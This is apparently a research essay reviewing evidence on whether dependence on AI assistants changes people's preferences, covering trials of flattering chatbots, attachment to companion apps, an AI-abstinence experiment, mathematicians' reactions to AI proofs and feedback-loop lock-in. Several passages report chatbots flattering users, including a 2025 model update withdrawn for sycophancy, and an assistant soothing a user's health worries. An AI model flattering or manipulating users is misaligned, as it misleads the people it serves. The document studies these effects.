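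Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a similar experiment by Hall and Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Some got one that agreed with them, some one that challenged them, and some a popular model with its ordinary settings. People liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who got the challenging one wrote more, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. Hall and Hart didn't test whether they made better decisions. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

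A study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng at Stanford, found the same preference. People who talked to an agreeable AI about their conflicts became less empathetic and more certain that they were right, but they still preferred it (Stanford, 2026). They also trusted its answers more, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts*.

The participants in the experiment with three styles presumably liked flattery already, since they chose after only three exchanges with each AI, which is hardly enough time to acquire a taste. People also enjoyed agreement long before chatbots existed. All this is therefore weak evidence that AI has taught people to want flattery. AI seems to have adapted to what people already liked. Lee recounts that OpenAI began using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal in April 2025. The updated model flattered users so conspicuously that the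 company started withdrawing it three days later.

Flattery from an AI could still make people want more of it. The obvious test is to combine the two experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants would spend three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, then try all three styles and pick one. If more people chose flattery after weeks of it than after weeks of neutral replies, they would have adapted to what they were given. Some people might also come to like an AI that argues with them if they kept using it, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew to like the cold versions more over a month.

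### Grief, attachment and addiction

Averages can hide a small number of people who become very attached. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two abrupt changes to AI products. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the model it replaced. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. Some wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

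People who use an assistant only as a means to an end should welcome a better one. Grief at a replacement suggests that some users wanted that particular companion for its own sake. But the new versions were worse at what these users had come for, so some of the anger may be ordinary annoyance at a worse service. De Freitas also acknowledges that people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are likely to be unusually keen on it. He thinks attachment to an AI leaves people vulnerable to whatever the company does next, though he doesn't consider the attachment a problem in itself.

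It is unclear whether any of this amounts to addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of people's reactions to losing an AI companion, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that emotional dependency on these systems is a clinical disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes Replika users' reactions as similar to withdrawal, but doesn't call them diagnosable.

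Questionnaires on AI dependence don't help much, since many take their items from ones on social media or smartphone addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the AI questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on a useful tool.

A diagnosis wouldn't settle whether someone's preferences have changed. Nadia could gradually come to prefer an AI to her sister without any craving or distress, so a clinician would have no reason to see her.

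### What people did afterwards

Some trials of companion chatbots found no shift. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or to a control group, and found no overall effect on their relationships with other people. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, people who had regular friendly chats with an AI ended up no fonder of it and no more dependent on it than people who kept a journal. A trial with 183 people could easily miss an effect of the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found, so these results are stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

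Almost all of this evidence consists of what people said they would do, but one trial provides some evidence of what they did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers assigned first-year university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting with another first-year student they didn't know, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. After the trial ended, 14% of those with the chatbot kept texting it, and 33% of those with a human partner kept texting them, according to Julia Freeland Fisher in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging*.

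Only one student in seven went back to the AI after confiding in it for two weeks, which suggests that the experience didn't leave most of them with a strong desire for more. The comparison with a human partner isn't entirely fair to Sam, because another student can send the first message and make it awkward not to reply. But some students may have switched to another AI, such as ChatGPT, without the researchers counting it. The students were also surrounded by people their own age. UBC quotes Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, as saying that AI companions might be more valuable to people who are more isolated. Those people also have the most trouble finding a human alternative.

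## Do AI assistants displace activities people value?

The displacement claim is that people who can get a result from an AI assistant do less of the activity that used to produce it, and then stop wanting to do it. People can also do less of an activity and still want to do it. Most of the relevant experiments measure how much people do, and only a few come close to measuring whether they still want to do it.

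### Two weeks without AI

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Few relied on AI for company. 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. But participants spent more time with other people when they gave AI up.

Over the two weeks, in-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the two-week group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. Mood and general wellbeing showed no detectable change.

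Working time didn't change detectably either. This is a little surprising, because assistants are supposed to save time. If people spend some of that time with friends, losing the assistant should have meant longer working days and fewer evenings out. But the researchers measured only hours, so people may have got less done in the same time.

About 8% of participants who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an assistant, such as a recipe or ideas for work. About 19% described seeking more interaction in general, and 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. Another 42% noticed little or no change. These accounts suggest that using an assistant can displace contact with people even when the user isn't trying to avoid them, as when someone asks ChatGPT how long to roast a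 chicken instead of ringing her mother.

### Losing the wish or losing the excuse

Suppose Tom used to ring his mother most Sundays with a cooking question, and they would end up talking for an hour. Now he asks an assistant instead. If he loses the assistant and starts ringing her again, he may have wanted to talk to her all along and lacked an excuse, or he may only want the recipe.

Contact rose quickly in the trial, so it is unlikely that many people had lost the wish for company altogether. The rise fits better with a loss of opportunity, where AI had removed occasions for talking that people had not meant to avoid. But the gap between the two groups in how many people they saw each day also widened over the fortnight. If participants had only needed somebody to answer their questions, contact should have jumped on the first day and then stayed level. Perhaps old habits were coming back,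 people were discovering that they liked the company, or plans such as dinners took a few days to arrange.

The best time to look for a change in preference is after people get their assistants back, because someone who no longer needs to call a parent for recipes will call only if they want to talk. Two weeks after access returned, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant when access returned. The follow-up measured feelings and AI use but not how many people participants were seeing, so it can't show whether the extra contact lasted.

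These people also said they were using AI less, but the available ChatGPT records didn't clearly support this. If the records are right, two weeks of better social contact did little to reduce their desire to use AI. They may have been less lonely because they had revived a few friendships, while still wanting the same things as before.

Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. People who went two weeks without AI, for an $80 bonus, probably formed a view of how the break was supposed to affect them. People in the one-day group earned a bonus of less than $6 and had less to form a view about. Feelings of competence are especially open to this problem, since getting through the two weeks was itself an achievement.

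Loneliness fell most among people who had held a ChatGPT account longest, while daily use made no difference. One would expect this if displacement builds up slowly, as people stop asking one colleague and then another. But early users may differ from later ones in other ways, which is Heckman's problem again. The trial of flattering AI by Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in social time between users of the flattering and neutral versions, but both groups used an AI, so the comparison would not reveal contact that AI use displaced in both.

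### Giving up on fractions

Many tasks bring people into contact with others as a by-product. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the tasks themselves, which recruited 1,222 Americans. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Some had an assistant in a sidebar that had already been given the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions. Each session took about 15 minutes.

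Participants could skip any problem. Pay didn't depend on getting answers right, and a wrong answer cost nothing.

| Task | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

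The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was very bad at fractions could still solve three by copying from the assistant. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the assistant. The gap in how often people skipped problems then shrank to a size that chance could easily produce, but the gap in correct answers remained.

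Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of lower motivation, independent of ability, because anyone can type in a guess. But someone who finds a problem harder has more reason to skip it, even if she is as willing to make an effort as anyone else. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, seeing the correct solution after every mistake. The people with the assistant more likely missed out on the improvement from this practice than forgot how to do fractions in ten minutes.

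In the first experiment, people who had used AI attempted 80% of the final problems and solved 57%, so they got about 71% of their attempts right. The others got 83% right. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the others and kept their 71% accuracy, they would have solved about 63% of the problems. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 17 percentage points between the groups, and for a similar share of the gap, about two-fifths, in the other two experiments. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, either because people lacked practice or because they didn't try very hard.

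Paying participants a dollar per correct answer would help separate skill from willingness. If both groups then did equally well, those who had used AI could have solved the problems all along but had been unwilling to. If they attempted every problem and still did worse, lack of practice would be the better explanation.

How people used the assistant may also matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers. They later skipped 13% of problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints or clarifications. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, and people in a hurry might both ask for answers and skip problems. The few who reported ignoring the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to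 improve someone's skills, so these people were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a problem solved in seconds, solving one by hand feels slower than it used to. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so the reluctance to work by hand might have worn off soon afterwards. The participants were also doing fractions for a flat fee of a few dollars. Probably few of them valued the task for its own sake, so the experiments don't show what happens to activities that people do value in that way.

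### Bored without help

Psychologists call the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable "intrinsic motivation", which is close to wanting to take part in a practice for its own sake. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Suqing Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments that measured it in about 3,500 people. Participants did an everyday work task, such as drafting an email or a social media post, either with ChatGPT or alone, and then did a different task alone. When those who had used ChatGPT moved to the second task, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. They also felt more in control than they had while working with ChatGPT.

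Lack of practice explains these results less well than it explained the fractions results, because drafting an email does little to prepare people for a different task. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people were less willing, rather than less able, to work alone. But they measured how people felt within minutes of losing the help, and a task can seem dull because of what came before it.

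A passing feeling could still matter if people had it every day. Someone who switches between assisted and unassisted work all week might come to associate unassisted work with boredom, avoid it, get rusty, and enjoy it even less. Testing this would take months of repeated measurement, but each of these experiments lasted a single session.

### What mathematicians want from mathematics

Mathematics is a better place to look for people who no longer want to do something they valued. Professional mathematicians could usually earn more elsewhere, and many say they do mathematics for love. AI has also become good at it very quickly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the field's most famous problems. Three days later, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal,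 one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It used to be a good proxy because solving a famous problem usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can produce the solution before anyone understands it, and the understanding may never follow, so the theorem becomes what Borgmann calls a commodity. The medallists also worry about students, whose supervisors often choose problems for the skills they teach rather than for the answers.

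Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs, and some proofs are so long that no individual can fully absorb them. He writes that it may take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. He may well be right about the field, but the displacement claim is about individual mathematicians, who might not want to spend their time interpreting AI output.

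In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked 268 graduate students and postdocs a similar question. The three, all graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributed the survey through email lists and word of mouth between mid-September and early October, and they warn against treating it as rigorous data. Respondents chose up to five favourite things about being in mathematics. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty both ranked above solving problems.

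More than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave the field than have "proof digestion" as their main creative work, DeepTech reports. The term covers giving talks, writing survey articles and other work that helps a community understand a proof somebody has already checked. Their priorities might have suggested that they would welcome a future in which AI finds the proofs and they work out what the proofs mean.

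One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across and see that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the rock in the valley, so you don't know why the bridge had to be there. For this mathematician, finding a proof is part of coming to understand, much as MacIntyre thought that people can get the internal goods of chess only by playing. Another respondent doubted whether anyone would pay for proof digestion on a large scale. The question was about a career, so a "no" could express either view.

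### Losing the wish or losing the job

In the same survey, 69.9% of respondents said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) adds that 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more motivated. Their views may have changed again since the survey, because almost all of them answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions on 6 October, and all of them answered before a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November.

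These large numbers aren't evidence that depending on AI makes people stop wanting to do mathematics. About 76% of respondents also expected AI to make a permanent academic job harder to get, and that prospect can discourage people who have never used an AI assistant.

Young scientists in another field had recently become discouraged for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs in the US shortly after the government began cutting and freezing research grants in 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than what they recalled feeling six months earlier. Satisfaction with having done a PhD was also down by 16 points. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI or the cuts did more damage. But worse prospects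 alone can evidently make people less keen on a research career and less satisfied with having trained for one.

One PhD student among the mathematicians who commented found AI "incredibly demotivating" and avoided using it for fear of never learning to solve problems. Others had become reluctant to start long projects, or to talk about them, in case someone using an AI system finished first.

AI can also take away the feeling of being needed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anybody needs him to, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The children who filled the firebox in Borgmann's example felt needed, and a gas boiler would have ended that however much they liked carrying wood. Being useful may be a large part of the reward for some mathematicians, who would lose it even if they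 never used AI and enjoyed proving things as much as before.

The comments from people who do use AI are more relevant to dependence, and they describe different changes. One respondent sometimes has AI explain the arguments in a paper step by step, and finds it harder each time to work through one unaided. This person doesn't want to lose that skill, and sees no point in being a mathematician who can't do mathematics. Another used AI to solve several research questions and was excited by the solutions, but missed the struggle of solving them, so this person still wanted the activity despite doing less of it.

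The respondent who came closest to losing a desire had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong. AI immediately found a much shorter one. This person now considers such proofs meaningless and has moved on to more conceptual work. They may have changed their mind about whether the effort is worthwhile, rather than about how enjoyable it would be. Another respondent was unconcerned because they had only ever wanted to know the answers, however they were found.

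Among respondents who use AI for research, about 55% said they don't enjoy it and 31% said they do. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that, of those who described their use, 54% had used AI to prove specific results but only 13% to generate complete proofs. One person would prefer never to use AI but felt pushed to keep up with those who do. People in a competitive field can therefore give up a way of working they like while still liking it just as much.

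Researchers could separate dependence from career worries by studying people whose livelihood doesn't depend on proving theorems, such as amateurs or professors close to retirement. They could randomly give half of them an assistant that supplies whole proofs and the rest one that only offers hints. After a year, they could offer everyone a free afternoon to work on a good problem, with no assistant and no prospect of publication. If fewer people from the whole-proof group turned up, fear for their jobs couldn't explain it. The researchers would also have to check that those people hadn't just become worse at solving problems.

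Losing some of the external rewards might leave mathematics with people who care more about the internal ones. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to move the profession away from counting papers and arguing over who proved something first, and towards understanding. They also want the profession to respect those who choose not to use AI. A survey respondent similarly predicted that there will still be mathematicians, but they will be "a different crowd". If so, a future survey could find that mathematicians love mathematics more than today's do, even though no individual's feelings had changed.

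### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts must be dormant or duplicates, and the pandemic and a popular television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, brought in many beginners. Even so, the figures strongly suggest that people can still want to do something after a machine does it better.

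The evidence from Go is thinner. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. A survey of the International Go Federation's member countries that year found over 20 million current players, but a single count can't show a trend. Japan had been losing Go players for decades before AlphaGo, so any later decline there may have little to do with AI. Lee retired in 2019, saying one reason was that AI could not be beaten. Other professionals kept playing, and many now train with AI.

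Being surpassed by a machine is different from depending on one, however. The rules of chess protect the activity by forbidding players to consult a program during a game, and players can still use one afterwards to find their mistakes. Chess moves also have no use outside the game, so a program that supplies the best move in any position doesn't replace the experience of trying to beat someone you know.

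Mathematics differs from chess in both respects. Other people need some of the theorems, and universities and governments pay mathematicians partly to produce them. Spectators pay to watch the best chess players because they are human, but few would pay to watch mathematicians work. So mathematics could thrive as a pastime, as chess has, while supporting far fewer careers. One respondent thought that people who believe mathematics is beautiful have no good reason to quit just because AI does it better. That is a fair point about the wish to do mathematics, but it doesn't address how mathematicians would earn a living.

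Mathematicians could also copy the rule against outside help, but it works only if everyone follows it. One research group in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had agreed to use little AI on a problem, and none to find ideas. They described the work to a visiting graduate student, who later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof.

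## Do AI assistants narrow the range of goals people pursue?

The narrowing claim, that people drop the goals a tool serves badly, is about a person's whole range of goals. Giving up a hobby or a way of doing mathematics doesn't show that this range has narrowed, because the person may take up two other activities.

People who worry that AI is making the world narrower often mean something other than each person pursuing fewer goals. They may mean that different people are coming to want the same things, or only that everyone's emails and essays are starting to sound the same.

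Suppose four neighbours have two hobbies each, all different, and then they all get an AI assistant. Each gives up one hobby that the assistant can't help with, such as singing in a choir, and takes up the same two that it makes easy, making songs and building apps. Each person's range of hobbies has grown from two to three, but the street's has shrunk from eight to six (four old and two new). Any two neighbours now share two of their three hobbies.

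The neighbours might also have kept all their old hobbies and only asked the assistant to write their party invitations. The invitations could then be almost identical, even though one was for birdwatchers and another for bakers.

### Texts that sound alike

The evidence of narrowing is strongest for texts. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on how language models affect people's language, perspectives and reasoning. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which favours common phrases and arguments over unusual ones. Training on human approval tends to reduce variety further. In one study the paper reviews, college application essays written by language models resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within each group. Writing style has also become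 less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers.

Sourati and colleagues also report that AI-written text reveals less about its author. Ticong (2026) gives a medical example in *AI Chatbots Could Be Making Personal Expression Less Personal*. Repetition, simple sentences and misspellings can be early clues to Alzheimer's risk, and an AI system that tidies up someone's writing removes them. AI could also remove clues about what people want. Two applicants with very different hopes for college could submit much the same essay, so similar texts are weak evidence of similar aims. In the 200-person trial by Rahman and colleagues, talking to an assistant did not make the aims people put first detectably more similar.

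Brainstorming is more worrying, because an idea about what to do is closer to a goal than a turn of phrase is. Ticong reports that brainstorming with AI can help people come up with more ideas, but that the ideas are more alike. If the four neighbours each ask an assistant how to spend a free Saturday, each may get five suggestions she would never have thought of, but the lists may be so similar that all four choose the same farmers' market.

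### Where scientists look

Scientists leave a public record of what they chose to work on, so science is a good place to look for people converging on the same goals. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. It used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and then measured how spread out batches of papers were. Batches of papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than batches that didn't. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

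AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything close to 4.63%. Part of the gap may come from the method. Hao and colleagues identified AI papers by their titles and abstracts, then used the papers' text to judge how similar they were. Papers that all mention neural networks will look slightly more alike even if they are about very different things.

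Still, the details look much like the street with six hobbies. On average, an AI paper and the papers that cite it cover 3.46% more ground than a non-AI paper and its citing papers, so individual AI papers don't seem to lead to narrower work. But papers that cite the same AI paper are 22% less likely to engage with each other, and Hao and colleagues think many scientists are crowding around the same popular problems without paying much attention to each other.

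Hao and colleagues found that scientists tend to use AI on topics with plenty of data, and that funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact had almost no relationship to where they used it. They say the questions most likely to get less attention include those about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce. This is roughly what the narrowing claim predicts for a tool that needs data. But a scientist who moves to a data-rich topic because it will get her published may still care just as much about how life began. The study also can't fully establish that AI caused the differences, and most of the AI it covered was software for finding patterns in data, which is very different from an assistant.

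A tool that supplies missing data can have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists otherwise have to work out in slow experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold therefore drew scientists towards less-studied proteins. (Early-stage drug development hasn't followed them so far.)

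An assistant's suggestions could plausibly become scientists' goals. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who had a specific question usually supplied the idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it. When they were still exploring directions, they often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. So they rely on its ideas most when they are least sure of their goals, and thousands of other scientists may be getting similar ideas.

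How much people use an assistant for something is a poor guide to how much they care about it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it finds that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they say are hardest. A scientist who hands over her routine coding may do so to have more time for the hard problem.

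### Hearing your own opinion back

An assistant could also make people more alike by learning from them and repeating what it learned. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls the possible result lock-in, in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant.

Suppose Priya is fairly sure that her town's population is falling. An assistant learns this belief from her and her neighbours and later repeats it to her. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle continues without anyone having counted the population.

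In the model that Qiu and colleagues use, the assistant gives some weight to each person's view, and each person gives some weight to the assistant's view relative to her own. If the product of these two weights and the number of users is above 1, the group will never settle on the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so each round of feedback between the users and the assistant multiplies the confidence they take from each other by four, and new evidence can't correct it fast enough. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and that borrowed confidence shrinks with each round.

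The condition is easy to meet with fixed weights, but an assistant with more users should give each of them less weight. If it roughly averages the views of 100 people, giving each a weight of 0.01, the result equals the weight that people give the assistant. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the assistant more than they trust themselves.

The model is also about facts, such as the population of Priya's town, whereas there is no right answer about whether she should want to sing in a choir. A similar loop could affect what people want if they took an assistant's suggestions as independent evidence of what is worth wanting, but they would first have to delegate some of that judgement to it.

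Qiu and colleagues simulated how lock-in might happen by having a small language model play 100 people with opinions on topics such as population decline. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that had been summarising their opinions, and they ended up clustered near one extreme. Real people may not converge as readily. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 530 real people in *PRISM-X*, and the imitations were far more alike than the people themselves.

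Qiu and colleagues also measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, using about 838,000 real conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT. Over about a year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. At each of the three model updates they could examine, the trend in variety turned downwards. A feedback loop would produce this pattern if each new version had learned from more recent users.

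But new versions may also attract different users or different uses. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and don't know why the declines happened. A user who stops asking a chatbot about religion may also still be interested in religion, but no longer in the chatbot's opinion of it.

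### What 530 people still wanted from AI

The human participants in *PRISM-X* hardly changed what they wanted from AI. In November 2023, they each wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. When researchers returned to them in September 2025, daily use of language models had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it, usually only a little. Only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025.

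This is evidence about how people want AI to behave, but it reveals very little about what they want from life. A man could ask for accurate and polite answers in both years, yet give up painting, leave his church and take up trading shares in between. Someone whose goals haven't changed might also want blunter answers after tiring of flattery.

People may not have wanted very distinctive things from AI in the first place. Participants rated a model trained on their own preferences only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everyone's. This small gap could also mean the training captured differences between people's preferences poorly.

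The 92% is also a generous measure, because people were reading their own words. The choice blindness experiments suggest that people can agree with a statement they are told is theirs without much conviction. A stricter test would show some participants someone else's statement and count how many accepted it.

In 2023, the participants also described their personal values and guiding principles. If they did so again, researchers could check whether the people whose AI use had grown most now listed fewer aims than before, or had come to list the same aims as each other. About a quarter of the 530 participants hadn't increased their use and could serve as a rough comparison group.

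### More ideas than time

Some evidence suggests that individuals' ambitions are growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, about 41% of whom said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. If AI mainly led scientists to abandon questions, we wouldn't expect so many backlogs to grow.

However, a long list of hypotheses isn't necessarily varied. Forty new ideas about the same protein would lengthen a backlog without widening anyone's interests. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the survey didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses.

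In other answers, most of the scientists said that AI had made research agendas broader and more ambitious, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects. According to Gamble, the first answer was about their fields and the second about their own work. People usually know more about their own projects than about their whole field, so I would give the second answer more weight. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The survey may therefore overstate any effect of AI, good or bad.

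Outside science, the best evidence comes from interviews. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues visited 51 daily chatbot users in the US, Germany and Singapore in 2025. Most said AI had made them more capable, and many felt more futures were open to them. Lotte, a German flight attendant in her mid-forties, became a DJ after AI helped her make music that had been beyond her skills. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, perhaps because they had the most goals they couldn't reach without help.

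These people use AI every day, so one would expect them to be enthusiastic; anyone it had disappointed would probably have stopped. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, and that feeling more capable now may not make people more capable later. People can also take on a wider range of goals while keeping company with fewer people. Angela, an American who credited AI with helping her leave her partner and improve her health, said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT".

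Lotte could have taken up her new career with AI's help without wanting it any more than she did before. Suppose someone like her would give up 100 hours to be able to play her own music in a club. If learning to make it takes 300 hours, she won't bother. If AI cuts that to 60, she will start, even though her desire is no stronger. This is the reverse of what happened with Ana's letters, since making something easier can reveal a strong wish as well as a weak one.

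People who start an activity for some other reward can come to value it for its own sake. In Alasdair MacIntyre's example, a child who plays chess to win candy may come to love the game. Similarly, someone who makes music to impress a club owner may come to love making it. An assistant that does most of the composing gives her less chance to find out whether she loves it.

How people use the time they save also matters. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, told Beacock and colleagues that AI let her take two-hour lunches with coworkers instead of rushing back to her desk. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed saved nearly seven hours a week and put most of it back into research, which is closer to what Ellul would have expected.

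So people do seem to attempt more when things become easier to do, but it is much less clear that they come to want more kinds of things. None of these studies counted the same person's goals before and after she came to depend on an assistant, and the narrowing claim is about that change.

AI assistants could narrow the range of goals people pursue even while people's lists of ambitions grow. Suppose Lotte used to get a tenth of the way through a song in an hour, and with AI she can finish one. Sitting with a sick friend for an hour is no harder than it was, but she now gives up a whole song to do it, rather than a tenth of one.

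## When is a changed goal a harm, and how could an assistant avoid causing it?

If a student starts university planning to be a lawyer and leaves wanting to study mosses, her goals have changed, but we wouldn't normally say her lecturers had harmed her. Friends, jobs and children change what people want too. If depending on an AI assistant changes someone's goals, the change is a harm only if something else is wrong with it, such as how it happened or what the person thinks of it on reflection. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when such a change is a harm, mostly without AI in mind.

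### The fox and the grapes

People form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that this adjustment happens below awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Buddhist who trains herself to stop wanting grapes ends up with the same desires as the fox, but she has chosen them.

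Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's desires. If the fox no longer wants grapes, they have to say he loses nothing by being kept out of the vineyard. If desires could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and these utilitarians would have no basis for choosing one policy over another. A company that defends its assistant by pointing to satisfied users faces the same objection. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) raise a related challenge to the idea that recommender systems are justified because they satisfy preferences.

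Ana, who used to write ten letters a month and now writes three, doesn't fit the fable well, because she can still write to all her friends. She would be more like the fox if most of them had started replying with AI drafts. A real correspondence would then be hard to find, and she might tell herself that letters had always been a chore.

Adapting without noticing isn't always bad. A runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming without deciding to, and she would be no better off if she still longed to run.

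### Approving of what you want

Frankfurt (2005) says people can judge their own desires because they have a "peculiar knack" for stepping back from their thoughts and watching them. His best-known examples, from 1971, are drug addicts. The unwilling addict is like the smoker who wishes she didn't want a cigarette. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt considers this addict's will unfree because it isn't the will he wants to have. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it.

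One test of a changed goal is whether a person who stepped back would want to have her new desires. The willing addict is a hard case for this test because the drug may have made him willing. Alice is another hard case, because her AI assistant soothed her worries about her health until she could eat fast food without guilt. Carroll and colleagues point out that she approves of the result, though it might have horrified her at the start.

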